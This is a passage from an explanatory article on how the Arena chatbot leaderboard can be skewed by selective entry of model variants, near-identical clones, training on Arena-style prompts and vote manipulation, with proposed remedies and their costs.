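| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The rise from 23.5% to 49.9% is the 112% gain in the paper's summary, and it equals about 200 points on Arena's scale. Scores on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, didn't improve, so the models had apparently learned to answer Arena's kind of prompt without learning more facts.

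Arena replied that the experiment used an AI judge and no human votes, so it can't show a 112% gain on Arena itself. Singh and colleagues had relied on a 98.6% correlation between Arena-Hard and the real ranking, but a correlation across ordinary models may not hold for a model trained on the same kind of prompts as the test. The comparison data was also mainly instruction following, mathematics, code and multilingual tasks. Everyday conversations from another source might have helped just as much, but the experiment didn't test this.

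Still, recent Arena data should help predict what its users will ask next. Of the prompts that Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% were sent to them again word for word in January 2025. Arena has since tightened its limits on repeated prompts, which reduces the benefit of memorising common ones but not the broader advantage of knowing what kinds of things users ask.

### The rules in late 2026

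Arena has adopted some of the paper's recommendations but not the two that would do most to prevent selective entry. Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every variant's score, with no way to withdraw it, and to set a public limit on variants, for example three at a time. Arena still lets a developer test several variants privately, limited only by Arena's capacity, and reports the results only to that developer. Its rules don't require anyone to disclose how many variants a developer tried before a release.

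A developer can choose among private scores, but once Arena begins testing a public model, the developer can't stop the test or keep the score from appearing. Arena also removes a model if the developer withdraws access within 30 days of its launch.

Other rules address the confusion that Meta caused by advertising the score of a Llama 4 version that nobody could download. A developer can get a score slightly before a model's full release if it offers the model in Arena's direct chat and publicly promises a general release within two weeks. It must also confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two turn out to differ, Arena removes the model from the ranking until it can test the released version.

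Arena's rules have changed in smaller ways since the version dated 30 April 2026. A model must now be available worldwide and come from the company that developed it. Arena previously stated that it might show new and leading models more often, but it no longer specifies which models benefit from its adjustments. The new wording gives Arena more freedom and makes the policy harder for outsiders to check.

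The rules also no longer include a limit on data sharing. In 2024, LMSYS promised developers samples of up to 20% of the votes on an unreleased model. Under the current rules, Arena shares conversation data to help developers improve their models.

### Entering near-copies of the same model

A developer can also exploit luck by publicly releasing several nearly identical models, which Hays and colleagues call cloning. Each copy collects its own votes, so each has a separate chance of getting a lucky score, and the developer benefits from whichever copy ranks highest.

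Suppose ten developers each enter one equally good model. Each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one of them enters five identical copies instead, there are 14 equally good entries and its chance rises to 5/14, or 36%. Collecting new votes doesn't remove this advantage, because all five copies stay in the ranking and the luckiest entry at any moment is on top.

Adding a copy also changes the competition for other models, which could in principle hurt the developer's own. Hays and colleagues proved that this effect is small when each pair of models has enough votes. With enough models and votes, one more copy therefore always helps a developer whose model has a realistic but uncertain chance of leading some table. A copy adds nothing if the model has no chance or is sure to win.

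One simulation used Arena's scores from 1 January 2026 to estimate how much entering copies of a model can improve its best rank. It treated those scores as the models' true strengths, added up to five copies of one model at a time, and drew new votes at random. Adding one copy raised some models' best entry by seven places or more. The gains were largest on tables with about 30 or fewer votes per pair of models, such as those for coding and expert prompts, and for models with many close rivals just above them.

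These are gains in position, so readers who use Arena's rank spreads would mostly see a group of tied models, but anyone who looks only at first place would be misled. A developer can also have several close entries without cheating. In July 2026, Arena added Claude Opus 5 to its text table at two effort settings, High and Max. Customers have good reason to compare the two, but listing both also gives Anthropic two chances at a lucky score.

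Hays and colleagues propose a remedy called You-Rank-We-Rank. Every developer must rank its own models before seeing the results, and no model may score higher than one its developer ranked above it. Suppose a developer enters two identical copies, X and Y, and ranks X first. If X earns 1500 points from the votes and Y earns 1520, the rule lowers Y to 1500. If X earns 1520 and Y earns 1500, both scores stand. The developer's best score is always X's score, so entering Y gives it no extra chance at a higher one.

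The method doesn't require Arena to detect copies, which is useful because a developer could disguise a copy by changing it slightly. If developers rank their models correctly, the method never increases the largest error in the scores and can make them more accurate. But if a developer mistakenly ranks a weak model first, none of its other models can score higher than that one, even if they are better.

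A developer might even rank its models wrongly on purpose. Suppose its private model is slightly better than its open one, but only the open one could lead a table. Ranking the private model first would put that chance at risk, so the developer has a reason to rank the open model first. Applying the rule separately within each table removes this incentive. Another version applies the rule only where two models' confidence intervals overlap, so a mistaken ranking can't override a difference that the votes clearly establish. Arena's current rules include nothing of this kind.

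### Votes and prompts chosen to help one model

Vote manipulation is a different problem because some people vote dishonestly or choose dishonestly what to vote on. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) reviews the earlier work. In 2025, Yangsibo Huang and colleagues, including Arena's founders Angelopoulos and Chiang, studied attackers who can recognise a model from its answers and vote for it whenever it appears. Rui Min and colleagues (2025) showed that attackers can also raise their favoured model's rank by voting in battles between other models, because its rank depends on its rivals' scores.

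Fleisig and colleagues then tested three kinds of manipulation on about 100,000 public Arena votes covering 55 models. The first is dishonest voting. The second is adding copies of another model that the favoured one does unusually well against. In the third, voters are sincere but stick to a language or subject in which their favourite excels.

| Method | Largest addition | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|
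| Dishonest votes, with scores recalculated before each one | 10,000 votes | 20 places |
| Dishonest votes, following a simple rule | 10,000 votes | 15 places |
| Copies of another model | 10 copies | 15 places |
| Sincere votes on favourable prompts | 10,000 votes | 15 places |
| Copies and favourable prompts together | Both of the above | 45 places |

Adding copies works because Bradley-Terry scores behave like a Borda count, in which a third model can change the order of two others. Adding copies usually moved a model by only one to seven places. The rise of 45 places is also exceptional. Only nine of the 55 models rose more than ten places when the researchers combined copies with favourable prompts, compared with 23 through dishonest voting alone.

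The simulations probably exaggerate the effects of copies and favourable prompts, because the researchers reused old results instead of collecting new ones. For the prompt attack, they found the language in which a model ranked highest, among languages with at least 20 battles, and added up to 10,000 repeats of the battles in that language. A model can rank high in one of some 40 languages because it was lucky in as few as 20 battles, which is the same selection effect as publishing the best of many variants. Repeating the battles gives those lucky results more weight. With new results from real voters, much of the advantage might vanish.

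But luck isn't the whole explanation. Models still rose by up to 14 places when the researchers grouped prompts by traits such as creativity and mathematics instead of by language. Those groups should contain far more battles, so luck should affect them less.

Measuring the changes in places also makes them look larger than they are. Dishonest voting most easily moved models just below a cluster of close rivals, where a small gain in points moves a model up many places. Models in second to fourth place were harder to move.

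Oyarhoseini and colleagues looked instead for the smallest number of changes that would replace the leader. In a set of 57,477 Arena votes, reversing three was enough. But an attacker can only add votes, not reverse other people's, and replacing the leader that way took nine. The top two models in that set were nearly tied, so nine votes is close to a worst case. On Arena's tables for image input and web development, they found no way to change the leader by adding votes, even when they allowed additions of up to 5% of the total, though their method can miss ways that exist.

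### From a fixed dataset to a live site

None of these studies shows that anyone has successfully rigged Arena's table. For ethical reasons, Fleisig and colleagues worked only on saved data, and their main results assume that attackers know which models they are looking at. In separate tests, they recognised open-weight models with more than 80% precision, but precision fell to around 40–50% for models available only through a company's servers. Misidentifying a model wastes some of an attacker's votes and may help a rival.

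A large dataset gives a ranking some protection from manipulation. Fleisig and colleagues found that the number of votes an attacker needs grows roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset. Arena's text table had 9.2 million votes in November 2026, so adding 10% would take more than 900,000 votes. Arena's smaller tables are easier to manipulate.

The total can give false reassurance about a new model, though, because a model's score depends mainly on its own votes. Gemini 4 Carbon had 4,255 votes in late November. A model with that many votes that had won half of its battles would gain about 32 points from about 430 extra wins. A model with the same win rate but 84,000 votes would need about 8,400 for the same gain.

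Random pairing makes even 430 votes hard to cast. If the model appears in 2% of battles, attackers would have to go through more than 21,000 battles to see it 430 times. They could vote strategically in the other battles too, but that would give Arena's filters more votes to check.

Those filters are the main difference between the live site and the simulations. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that Arena guards against bots, limits votes from each network address and detects malicious users. Arena also filters out people with unusual voting patterns, but it doesn't publish how many rigged votes these defences catch. In a test, LMSYS's early filter missed about half of the voters who were merely careless.

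The filters also miss some kinds of manipulation. Sincere votes on prompts chosen to favour one model look like the votes of someone who speaks Hungarian or writes a lot of code. A developer can manipulate the ranking by entering extra models, without casting any votes. Singh and colleagues point out that Arena tells developers when testing begins and what their models' code names are, which could help a dishonest developer organise votes.

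An operator could test its defences by hiring a team to attack a private copy of its ranking. The team would vote through the normal site, so that every filter applied, and the operator would exclude the team's votes from the published scores. The test would show how many rigged votes get through, which no simulation on saved votes can show.

### What the defences cost

The most direct defence against rigged votes is to require accounts and check that each belongs to a different person, as Scale AI does on Showdown. Attackers then have to recruit people instead of voting again from new browser windows. But some visitors won't register, and those who do may be less like ordinary users. People who ask about their health or their employer have good reason to prefer anonymity.

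Operators can look for voters whose choices consistently help one model, since honest votes on unrelated models should sometimes help it and sometimes hurt it. A strict filter will also remove sincere fans, and attackers can hide by casting some honest votes or dividing the votes among many people. Publishing the exact rule would let outsiders check that the operator applies it fairly, but it would also help attackers evade it.

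Fleisig and colleagues recommend preventing people from viewing many battles without voting, so that attackers can't wait for the model they want. This keeps the ranking open to everyone, but people who can't decide may guess, which adds noise. An operator could instead limit how many battles a person may skip in a row and keep the "tie" button.

Sincere votes can also skew a ranking if too many come from prompts that favour one model. To limit this, the operator can sort prompts into groups and give each group a fixed weight, so that a surge of questions in one language doesn't change that language's share of the score. The weights shouldn't all be equal, because if a language with 20 battles counted as much as English, a few votes in that language would have an enormous effect. Each group also needs a minimum number of votes, and someone has to decide how much weight each group gets.

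Fleisig and colleagues propose limiting the effect of added copies by giving more weight to wins by models that already do well. This reduced the largest rise from 15 places to eight, but increased the average rise from 2.74 to 2.81. It also changes the ranking when nobody is cheating. Limiting how many similar models a developer can enter would be simpler, but the operator would have to decide what counts as similar, and customers might lose useful comparisons between cheap and expensive versions.

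Publishing votes helps both auditors and attackers. Singh, Fleisig and their colleagues all relied on public votes, but attackers could study the same records. If an operator published votes after a delay of several months, researchers could still check how it calculated past rankings, while attackers would have to plan with old data.

Selective entry is easier to fix than manipulated votes, because the operator doesn't have to identify dishonest people. The operator can discard all votes cast before a model's release and publish how many variants the developer tested. Discarding those votes would delay a new model's score, probably by days, just when its developer most wants one. Publishing the number of variants might discourage some private testing, which attracts visitors to the site by giving them early access to unreleased models.
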